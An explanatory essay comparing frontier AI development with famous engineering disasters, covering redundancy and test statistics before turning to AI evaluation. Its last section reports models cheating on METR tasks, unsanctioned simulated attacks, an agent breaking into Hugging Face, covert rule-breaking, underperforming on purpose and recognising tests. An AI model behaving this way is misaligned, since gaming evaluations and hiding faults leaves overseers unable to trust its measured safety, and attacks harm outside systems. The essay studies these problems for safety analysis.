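# How frontier AI development differs from the industries behind famous engineering disasters

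## What is being compared, and when does a difference matter?

An engineering disaster is a large loss of life, property or natural environment that investigators can trace to how people designed, built, approved or operated a technical product. A standard case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Another is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted.

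A broken part is rarely the only cause of an engineering disaster. A rubber seal failed on *Challenger*, but engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, had argued the night before against launching in the cold. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of safety research to argue that people often knew of the hazards behind such disasters and did not act on them. They add that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. So a firm can fail to understand a fault either because nobody has found it or because somebody has, but that knowledge has not led decision-makers to act.

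Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A model's behaviour comes from its parameters, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training on large amounts of data. Engineers choose the data and the training method but do not write the behaviour line by line. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) stress in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that these models take great resources to produce and that one model can power many applications. The set of frontier models changes quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model capability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

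### The argument from engineering disasters

Writers on AI safety have drawn on engineering disasters for an argument in three steps:

1. Competitive pressure has led firms to release products before they understood the products' faults.
2. AI developers face similar pressure.
3. So faults in AI products may also go uncorrected until they do serious harm.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the Ford Pinto to show how firms come to offer the first product rather than the safest. In the 1960s Ford was losing American buyers to imported cars, and it set out to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. The fuel tank sat near the rear bumper and could explode in a rear collision. A jury later found Ford liable for deaths and injuries. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) had already made the same point with Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

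*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pressure weakens safety standards. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had openly recorded erosion of the seals, but each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. Launch dates kept slipping. Engineers had once been required to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance, in which a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to look normal because nothing has gone wrong yet.

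These cases show that pressure can have this effect, but not how often it does. Barkett and colleagues chose them because their records are unusually full, and say that they cannot supply a failure rate. Carmakers compete over every model, and most models never become a case study. NASA is also an awkward fit for a claim about competition, since it was a government agency behind on its launch schedule, so that claim rests mostly on Ford and Boeing. For these reasons, the conclusion is only that AI faults "may" go uncorrected.

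It is easier to show that AI developers are under pressure than to show that the pressure damages their safety work. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 12 models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, which brought their total for the year to 44 (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). This count shows how quickly the companies released models, but not whether any of them skimped on testing. Testimony from inside a developer comes closer to showing an effect on safety work. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) quote Mrinank Sharma, a former leader of a safeguards research team at Anthropic, on a phrase that staff there used: "we're building the aeroplane while flying it". They also quote a report that some employees had asked whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if its competitors carried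 on, an idea that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rejected.

The link from pressure to weaker testing rests more on expert judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one participant traced "quite severe harm scenarios" to corner-cutting on safety and pressure to deploy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that developers generally cut planned evaluations short when a rival announces a breakthrough. Barkett and colleagues more cautiously note that safety researchers have publicly left AI companies and that the companies have rewritten their safety policies. Both facts could reflect either eroding standards or organisations learning under difficult conditions. The pressure itself seems well supported, and its effect on safety work seems plausible, but there is little documentation of it.

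### Why the argument needs no sudden jump in capability

Much of the public debate in late 2026 concerns recursive self-improvement, when AI can train a more powerful successor on its own. Hashim and colleagues quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sees perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. Some of the alarm comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, review internal data and interview staff for the assessment. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders cannot easily check the wider findings, because Anthropic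 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this limitation in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that full disclosure could help other developers go faster.

The three-step argument would hold even if all of this turned out to be wrong. The shuttle gained no new capabilities before it failed. The same kind of seal eroded on flight after flight, then failed during a launch on a cold morning. A model that never improved could likewise be used millions of times with an unnoticed fault. Existing models already cause incidents. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

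People who dismiss the idea of a jump can also accept the argument. Kroll and colleagues regard talk of existential risk from hypothetical future AI as a distraction, yet they hold that the AI industry is repeating the organisational mistakes behind *Challenger*. Faster progress could still increase the danger by making a fault more damaging and leaving less time to repair it.

### Which similarities and differences count

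Drawing conclusions about AI developers from Ford and Boeing is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments. If a source domain resembles a target domain in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, then the target plausibly has that feature too.

The philosopher Mary Hesse analysed such arguments in 1966 with a pair of terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The positive analogy is the list of features that the two domains are known to share. The negative analogy is the list of known differences. Keynes had a third term, the neutral analogy, for features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target, and the conclusion of the argument always starts there. Hesse set the features side by side in two columns. A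 short version for the present case looks like this:

| | Aircraft and cars (source) | Frontier AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Firms gain by releasing before their rivals | Firms gain by releasing before their rivals |
| Positive analogy | Safety testing can delay a release | Safety testing can delay a release |
| Negative analogy | Engineers can often inspect a damaged part and measure the damage | Failure modes (the particular ways in which a product can fail) are diffuse and hard to measure |
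| Conclusion | Some faults went uncorrected until people died | Some faults may go uncorrected |

Hesse called the relations across a row horizontal and the relations down a column vertical. The vertical relation in the left-hand column is causal, because rivalry and the cost of delay helped leave faults uncorrected. Hesse required such a causal relation in the source, and held that an analogy fails once the source's essential properties turn out to belong to the negative analogy, meaning the properties the two cases don't share.

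Counting the rows in the table is a poor way to judge it, because some differences have no bearing on the conclusion. In 1932 the House of Lords held a maker of ginger beer liable to a customer who had fallen ill because of a dead snail in the bottle, on the principle that a manufacturer owes reasonable care to a consumer who has no chance to examine the product. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects. The chance to inspect mattered in these cases, while the obvious differences between a lift and a bottle of ginger beer did not.

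A difference can even strengthen an analogy. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which lends some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but the case for life is stronger for that period because cold hinders life.

The philosopher Paul Bartha built these points into a two-condition test, published in 2010. First, the source must have a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. Second, the target must have no critical difference, meaning one that removes something the connection depends on. The connection can take several forms, including a mathematical proof. In an argument about disasters it is causal, so the shared features must have helped produce the outcome.

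The failures at Ford and Boeing followed roughly the same causal chain. Competition shortened the time for finding faults, managers released the product with questions still open, and nobody outside the firm stopped them. Customers then encountered the fault, and the repair came late. A difference between aircraft and AI matters only if it changes one of these steps, as the absence of an outside inspector does. Barkett and colleagues concede that AI developers are substantially more aware of their risks than NASA, the nuclear regulator or Boeing were at comparable stages. That awareness could make managers more willing to delay a release. However, the obscurity of AI failure modes makes faults harder to find.

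### Four quantities that a difference can change

Bartha's test settles whether an analogy deserves to be taken seriously. Whether frontier AI is more or less dangerous than the history of aircraft and cars suggests is a question of degree. Four quantities break it down:

- The chance of failure per use, meaning each time somebody flies, drives or runs the product.
- The harm per failure, including harm to everyone whom the same fault reaches before anybody can respond.
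- The number of failures that people can survive and learn from.
- The speed of correction, from the first sign of a fault to a repair in every copy in use.

A failure that an industry survives is useful only if the industry learns from it. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, much as one would at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The operators regained control, so the event was a near miss, meaning that it could have caused harm but did not. Najmedin Meshkati and Sébastien Philippe, in the Belfer Center's *Public Policy Recommendations from the Control Room of the Three Mile Island*, recount that the regulator, the reactor's vendor and the plant's owner all failed to tell other plants of the same make what had happened. At the opposite extreme, an irrecoverable failure is so large that no later attempt can apply its lesson. Barkett and colleagues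 think that a sufficiently large AI failure could be irrecoverable, or could be too obscure for investigators to draw a lesson from. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* notes that safety rules almost always follow a catastrophe, so they can reduce repeats but cannot prevent the first one.

The comparison understates AI risk if applying the values for aircraft and cars to frontier AI would lead a person to expect too little harm, and overstates it if they would expect too much. Other things being equal, it understates the risk if AI fails more often per use, does more damage when it fails, provides fewer failures to learn from, or takes longer to correct. A cook who treats a pan of burning oil like burnt toast understates the danger, because burning oil can do far more harm. An editor who worries as much about a wrong quantity in an online recipe as about a misprint in a cookbook overstates the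 danger, because the website can be corrected within minutes, while the misprint stays in every copy sold.

One difference can raise one quantity and lower another. In an invented example, a carmaker has a million cars on the road, and a software fault causes one accident a day across the fleet. If workshops can repair 5,000 cars a day, the job takes 200 days. The number of unrepaired cars falls steadily, so the fault causes about 100 accidents before the last repair. An overnight software update that reaches every car at once cuts the total to about one.

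The repair could also introduce a fault that makes one car in a thousand crash on its first day. Workshops would have installed it in 5,000 cars before the reports came in, and five would crash. An overnight update would have installed it in all million, and a thousand would crash. The update corrects faults much faster, but a single bad repair does 200 times as much harm. On these figures, compared with the workshops, the update prevents 99 accidents each time and causes 995 extra accidents when the repair is bad, so it does more good than harm if fewer than about one repair in ten is bad.

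AI developers that run their models on their own servers are in much the same position, since they can replace a model for all its users at once. The carmaker could limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to 5,000 cars first and waiting a day, though the old fault would cause about one more accident in the meantime. Barkett and colleagues recommend a stricter version for AI, in which developers expand a release only when they have positive evidence that it is safe, and the people with authority to halt it are independent of the people who ship it. Competitive pressure can raise the share of bad repairs by shortening the tests, and it gives a firm a reason to skip the wait.

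## How do engineers know that an aircraft or a car is safe?

Before airlines can carry passengers on a new type of jetliner, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the design will almost never fail. For each system whose failure could bring the aircraft down, such as the flight controls, the usual target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this target is less extreme than it sounds. In the paper's example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours over a 30-year life. A system that only just meets the target has about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in that fleet, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

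Safe aircraft and cars fail so rarely that no manufacturer can test a prototype for long enough to measure the failure rate. Engineers instead measure the failure rate of each component in bench tests, then use those rates to calculate the failure rate of the whole system.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

The calculation relies on redundancy, which means fitting spare parts that can take over when others fail. Suppose a part has a 0.0001 chance of failing over a given period, and the aircraft carries two of them but can fly on one. If the two fail independently, so that the failure of one doesn't change the odds for the other, the chance of losing both is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 0.00000001. Bench tests can establish the one chance in 10,000, and multiplication turns it into one chance in 100 million without more testing. *When Failure is an Option*, by the sociologist John Downer (2009), points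 out that engineers therefore use redundancy to demonstrate reliability as well as to provide it.

The multiplication is only valid if the failures really are independent. A common cause, meaning one event that disables both parts, breaks it. The table shows the effect when some share of each part's failures comes from such a cause:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance of losing both parts |
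|---|---|
| None | 0.00000001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000002 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.00001 |

If only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the pair is a hundred times more likely to fail than the simple calculation suggests.

The aviation industry has several times failed to anticipate a common cause, a single event or error that affects several components meant to back each other up. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash, and the crew could restart them only after the aircraft had descended below the cloud. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems. On one Lockheed L-1011, the common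 cause was the maintenance staff, who had refitted the oil lines of all three engines without the seals that prevent leaks. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, by McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, describes an aircraft whose four generator control units sat close together in its belly, where an overflowing galley sink ruined them all.

Extra parts also add hazards. In Downer's hypothetical example, each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, one in ten failed engines explodes and destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on a single engine. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Boeing used the same reasoning, with far smaller probabilities, to argue for two engines on its 777.

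Because redundant parts can fail together, engineers separate them, shield them from one another and sometimes build them to different designs. These measures make aircraft safer, but nobody can say by how much, because measuring how likely the parts still are to fail together would require observing such failures.

### Why testing alone cannot reach the target

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Even a test that long with no failures would leave a lot of doubt, because a system that fails twice as often as the target allows, once every 500 million hours on average, would still have about a 14% chance of passing.

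Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This works because a product that fails with probability *p* on each trial has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of surviving *n* trials, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small and drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. To show a failure rate below one in a billion hours, the tester needs about three billion failure-free hours, which would take one copy of the product about 342,000 years, or a thousand copies running day and night about 342 years.

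Redundancy doesn't remove this problem. To confirm that fewer than one in 10,000 failures in the earlier pair of parts has a common cause, an engineer would need to see about 30,000 failures with no common cause among them, by the rule of three. Each part fails once in 10,000 periods, so this would take about 300 million periods of testing, the same number as a direct test of the pair.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion for computer programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software doesn't wear out. A bug is there from the start and causes a failure when the program receives an input that triggers it. One hope was that programmers could remove bugs as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In the first, the chance of failure per input fell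 from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough for an aircraft, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that the last faults in a program take so long to find because those that cause frequent failures turn up early, leaving the ones that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and testers can rule that out only by running the program for a long time again.

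Engineers also hoped to apply redundancy to software by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each run once per second and fail on one run in a million. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the vote goes wrong during an hour's flight is about one in 100 million. If they don't, it could be as high as one in a hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate power supplies and casings give engineers some physical reason to expect hardware to fail independently. Butler and Finelli see no comparable reason to expect this of programming errors, which come from human reasoning.

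The one-in-a-billion requirement that Littlewood and Strigini cite for civil aircraft explicitly excludes software faults. Developers instead follow a standard for how to write and check the code, currently DO-178C. McCormick and colleagues describe its aim as making the software do what its requirements specify. Other engineers are responsible for judging whether those requirements are safe.

Cars have a looser standard to meet, but self-driving cars face the same obstacle. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculates how far they would have to drive to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same rule of three, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse. That would take a hundred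 cars, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

A company that puts its cars into commercial service can collect mileage much faster, but it exposes the public to the cars before it has proved them safe. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout. If the company changes the driving software halfway, it has to justify counting the earlier miles.

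### Downer's explanation: a long record on a stable design

These results suggest that nobody should be able to predict the reliability of a new jetliner. Yet airlines have flown thousands of near-identical aircraft for long enough to check the predictions, which have mostly held up. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) examines this puzzle.

He argues that regulators don't really rely on the official method. In effect, they look at how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfy themselves that the changes in the new one will do no harm, and assume it will be about as reliable as they were. An army learns a rifle's reliability in much the same way, from how often that rifle has failed before.

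This works because the industry has a great deal of service experience, a record of how its product has performed in real use. It also works because of design stability, which means changing a design so little between versions that earlier service experience still applies. Downer argues that manufacturers have been refining the same basic airframe for almost 70 years. Electronic flight controls and composite materials both promised lighter aircraft and lower fuel bills, but manufacturers put them into jetliners only after air forces had flown with them for decades.

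Predicting a failure rate takes only these two things. An industry that kept building the same mediocre aircraft could predict quite accurately how often it would crash. To make aircraft safer, manufacturers also had to investigate failures and change the design in response, which the historian Edward Constant calls recursive practice. The lessons tend to be narrow. An investigation might show how metal cracks between rivets in a particular arrangement, on an aircraft with a particular manufacturing flaw, in damp and salty air. These lessons lose their value if the next aircraft has a different structure, so keeping the design stable preserves them.

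Long experience matters more as the reliability target gets stricter. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* compares a system that fails once in 10,000 hours with one that fails once in 100,000. The designers of the second have to anticipate conditions ten times as rare. When the target is one failure in a billion hours, designers are dealing with combinations of circumstances that nobody would think to test, but that airlines come across by flying.

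Design stability is a matter of degree, and this is probably the weakest part of Downer's argument. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as a radical innovation, and Downer has to set their view aside to call the design stable. Someone must also judge that a change is harmless, and that judgment relies on the tests and models he distrusts. He accepts that rigorous analysis is vital and claims only that it is not enough to establish reliability over anything close to a billion hours. A more modest version of his thesis seems right to us: tests and models can support a small change to a design with a long record, but a large change needs a new record.

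### Why the method does not carry over to Concorde or reactors

Concorde was a large step in aircraft design. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, which required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. One crashed, in Paris in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jetliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it.

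A single crash is weak evidence for a failure rate. One crash in 50,000 flights is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in two million. But this uncertainty supports Downer's wider argument. If Concorde had never crashed, the rule of three would have shown only that its crash rate was below about one in 17,000 flights, so its admirers could not have known from its record that it was as safe as other jetliners.

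Nuclear reactors have the same problem on a larger scale. Regulators require roughly the same hourly reliability of a reactor as of a jetliner, but only about 400 commercial reactors were operating worldwide in 2011. If all of them had run without an accident since the mid-1950s, they would have logged about 200 million hours, far short of three billion. Reactors also differ widely in type and generation, and builders adapt each plant to local earthquake and flood risks. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that one could infer little about plants elsewhere from those designs. Downer replies that one must then be able to infer equally little from the years without accidents.

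Nuclear regulators therefore actually have to rely on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to. So Downer expects reactors to be less reliable than officially calculated, and the record so far supports this. One estimate he cites is about one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, or 26 million hours.

### The reply that engineering needs useful knowledge

Downer reports how two historians of engineering answered this kind of scepticism. Walter Vincenti argued that engineers want useful knowledge, whether or not it is certain, and that philosophical doubts about tests rarely spoil their work. Constant similarly observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time".

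This seems correct for most engineering. A bridge builder who is unsure of the exact load can use thicker steel. Downer agrees, and objects only for products that must almost never fail, because small doubts about the analysis can then matter more than the failure rate it gives. Suppose an analysis finds that a product meets a target of one failure per billion hours, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it missed something and the true rate is one per 100,000 hours. That chance alone adds an expected one failure per 100 million hours, which is ten times the target.

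The two sides agree more than they seem to, since Constant's recursive practice is a large part of Downer's own explanation of why jetliners work. Vincenti and Constant show that engineers can build good products on imperfect knowledge, but not that they can know in advance that an unfamiliar product will meet an extreme target.

### The Comet and Aloha Airlines 243

Two famous aircraft failures involved metal fatigue, the weakening of metal under repeated loads. Engineers were already studying fatigue by 1849, and by the 1870s they had carefully documented how various alloys failed.

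The de Havilland Comet was an early jet airliner. An airliner's cabin is pressurized at altitude, so the aircraft's skin stretches and relaxes on each flight. On the Comet, stress built up at the corners of the square windows until cracks formed. The manufacturer had run pressure tests, but they did not reproduce some of the conditions that mattered. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the sea, and less than three months later a second Comet failed in the same way. Investigators established the cause only after the second loss, and aircraft have had oval windows ever since.

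By 1988 engineers knew much more about fatigue, and Boeing had designed the 737 to survive it. Metal straps divided the fuselage into panels ten inches square to stop a crack from spreading. If the skin tore, a single flap was supposed to open and let the air out safely. The structure could also tolerate a crack 40 inches long. Boeing put half a fuselage through 150,000 pressure cycles, twice the number it expected in the aircraft's life, and found no major cracks.

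On 28 April 1988 an 18-foot section of the roof tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant died and 65 people were injured, but the pilots managed to land. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) draws on the official investigation to explain why inspections and the straps meant to stop cracks did not prevent the accident. Boeing's engineers believed that a small crack would take so long to reach 40 inches that inspectors would find it first. But on this aircraft many tiny cracks had formed along a row of rivets, and they joined almost at once into a crack too long for the straps to stop.

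Boeing's pressure test missed the weakness in the Aloha aircraft's fuselage because Boeing treated the number of flights as the main cause of fatigue. It tested a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry building. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had spent its life in warm, salty air. Poor bonding had left gaps between its metal sheets, where salt water got in and corroded them.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a reasonable engineering belief that turns out to be false. He thinks such accidents are unavoidable, but better inspections might have caught the damage to the Aloha aircraft. The investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme, though Aloha insisted it had met the rules. The industry also already knew that flaws in some early 737s could crack the skin. Still, nobody seems to have expected the cracks to join so quickly, and inspectors who believed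 they had time had less reason to hurry.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Early reports suggested that someone had left out the bolts. Preventing this required no new knowledge, and Downer treats it as a sign of decline at Boeing. An aircraft with a stable design and a good record stays safe only while the manufacturer keeps up the routine work behind that record.

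### How far is "well-understood physics" true?

Engineers can rely on well-understood physics, within limits, to show that an aircraft's materials and parts are safe. A mechanical engineer can choose a part's strength and add a margin, because a slightly heavier load usually has only a slightly larger effect. Littlewood and Strigini note that software lacks this continuity, since it fails on particular combinations of inputs that may look quite ordinary.

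Physics also helps after a failure. Investigators can find a crack, see where it began and change the shape of a window. Boeing's 787 suffered two battery fires soon after it entered service, and McCormick and colleagues expect investigation to resolve such battery problems because they have physical causes.

It is much less true of a whole aircraft in use. Fatigue specialists admit that even their most elaborate calculations for a real airframe are informed guesses. McCormick and colleagues point out that engineers learned how hail behaves inside a modern jet engine only after both engines of an airliner had failed. The basic physics of ice was already understood, but nobody had known that it mattered there, and a safety analyst can't ask about a danger nobody has thought of. McCormick and colleagues describe some established safety practice as "cumulative scar tissue" from earlier accidents.

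Frontier AI therefore differs from aircraft in two ways that are easy to confuse. Engineers can use mechanics to calculate a beam's strength from its dimensions, but AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's behaviour from its parameters. They also replace their models every few months, so they rarely build up a long record on a stable design. Downer's work suggests that the lack of a long record is at least as serious as the lack of theory. The Comet's designers understood the mechanics but learned about the problem with its windows only after two crashes. Better theory would make AI faults easier to find and repair, but a developer would still have to show that the old model's record applies to the new one.

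## What do behavioural evaluations of AI models show, and what can they miss?

AI developers train a model as a whole, so they can't work out its failure rate from bench tests on parts, as aircraft engineers do. They have the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and adjust its parameters slightly after each error. In further training, they reward the answers and actions they prefer. If the finished model refuses to help a burglar, the refusal results from all these adjustments rather than from a separate component with a known failure rate.

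Some standard software checks also become meaningless when applied to neural networks. Developers of aviation software measure coverage, the share of a program that their tests have exercised, to find untested code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a neural network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

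Developers and outside testers therefore rely on behavioural evaluation. They give a model tasks and grade what it does, rather than working out its behaviour from how it works inside.

### How an evaluation works

METR's time-horizon test is a behavioural evaluation that measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need for the same task.

1. The testers choose tasks. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.
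2. They draw out the model's best effort, which they call elicitation. They give it tools, clear instructions and enough computing time. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that raising the cap on computing changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the whole field seems to advance.
3. They grade each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. They extrapolate. METR estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Somebody then has to argue from that number to a conclusion about use, such as whether the model could take over AI research.

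A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers failed to draw out its full ability, so evaluations are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't.

The third step went wrong when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts:

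| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The test was supposed to support METR's conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it contributed little. METR based that conclusion, which may well be right, on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

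Cheating also occurs outside METR's tasks and in more than one model. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times on realistic tasks and sees no serious failure. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 0.03% of such runs. If customers run the model a million times a day, up to 300 failures a day would still be consistent with the test results. To lower that upper bound to one a day, the developer would need about three million runs without a serious failure.

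Whether 300 failures a day are tolerable depends on what the model is doing. A company could tolerate 300 clumsy emails but perhaps not 300 deleted customer databases.

The calculation also treats the runs as independent samples of the tasks customers will set. A team that tries 100 tasks 100 times each has 10,000 runs, but it has learned little about any other tasks.

### No complete specification of correct behaviour

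Testers can count failures only after someone has defined what a failure is. An engineer can define it completely for a temperature sensor, as a maximum error over a range of conditions. A general-purpose model receives requests that its developers never imagined, so their list of right and wrong behaviour will always be incomplete. Even for the much narrower systems used in aviation, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA (2026), says it may be hard to describe learned behaviour fully through requirements.

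In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The attacks took place in simulations, so they harmed nobody.

OpenAI, however, says that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI was summarising all its alignment evaluations, while AISI looked at one kind of misbehaviour. But a customer who saw only one of the results would be misled about at least some uses of the two models. There is no agreed list of situations, weighted by importance, that would settle which model is safer.

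AISI's result also doesn't predict how the model will behave in ordinary use, because the simulations gave it an opportunity to attack something and most customers' tasks don't.

### When use differs from the test

A distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions of testing and use, removes the guarantee that a clean test record gives. In the earlier example, suppose that the 10,000 test runs left out a kind of job that makes up 1% of customers' requests, perhaps jobs that last for days instead of minutes. If the model fails on 5% of those, it fails 500 times a day, which exceeds the supposed limit of 300 even though the test was sound and the developer's arithmetic was correct. If the developer had included the long jobs in their true proportion, they would have made up about 100 of the test runs, and the chance of seeing no failure among them would have been under 1%.

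Boeing made a similar mistake when it tested a new 737 fuselage in a dry building, although airlines flew old ones through salty air. Boeing could have listed temperature, humidity and age as conditions to vary. When a model takes any text as input, evaluators have a hard time listing the conditions, let alone identifying which combinations the test has left out.

The difference can also make test results too pessimistic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. These conditions help testers find the worst that a model can do, but they are poorly suited to estimating how often things will go wrong for customers who have the filters on.

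### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. A model might behave better during a test for this reason, whereas Boeing's test fuselage could not. Volkswagen's engineers produced a similar effect in cars by writing software that detected an emissions test and cut the car's pollution while the test lasted. Training can produce the same pattern in an AI model without anyone writing such code or intending the result.

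*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose, using 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments. A new form of training cut the OpenAI o3 model's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%.

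The researchers could not rule out that some of this large apparent improvement in safety came from the models recognising tests. The models' chains of thought, the text they generate while working towards an answer, often included statements that the situation was probably a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased the models' awareness of being tested and more common when they reduced it.

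Models recognise tests at varying rates. In April 2026 AISI described an AI agent that worked out the name of the organisation running its test environment, despite AISI's initial precautions. In another AISI study from the same month, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, models failed to reliably tell tests from real use, according to a summary on the website Nexairi Mentis. So testers can apparently build scenarios realistic enough to fool some models. It is less clear whether they can keep doing so as models improve.

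Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well whenever it does. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day. In practice, the developer would not know what share of tests the model recognised, because signs of a test can influence a model without the model mentioning them.

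METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning alone, no test result would count as good news. METR therefore also considers whether the developer has trained the model in ways that reward concealment and what the developer's monitoring of internal use has found. An outside tester needs deep access to the company's systems to check either.

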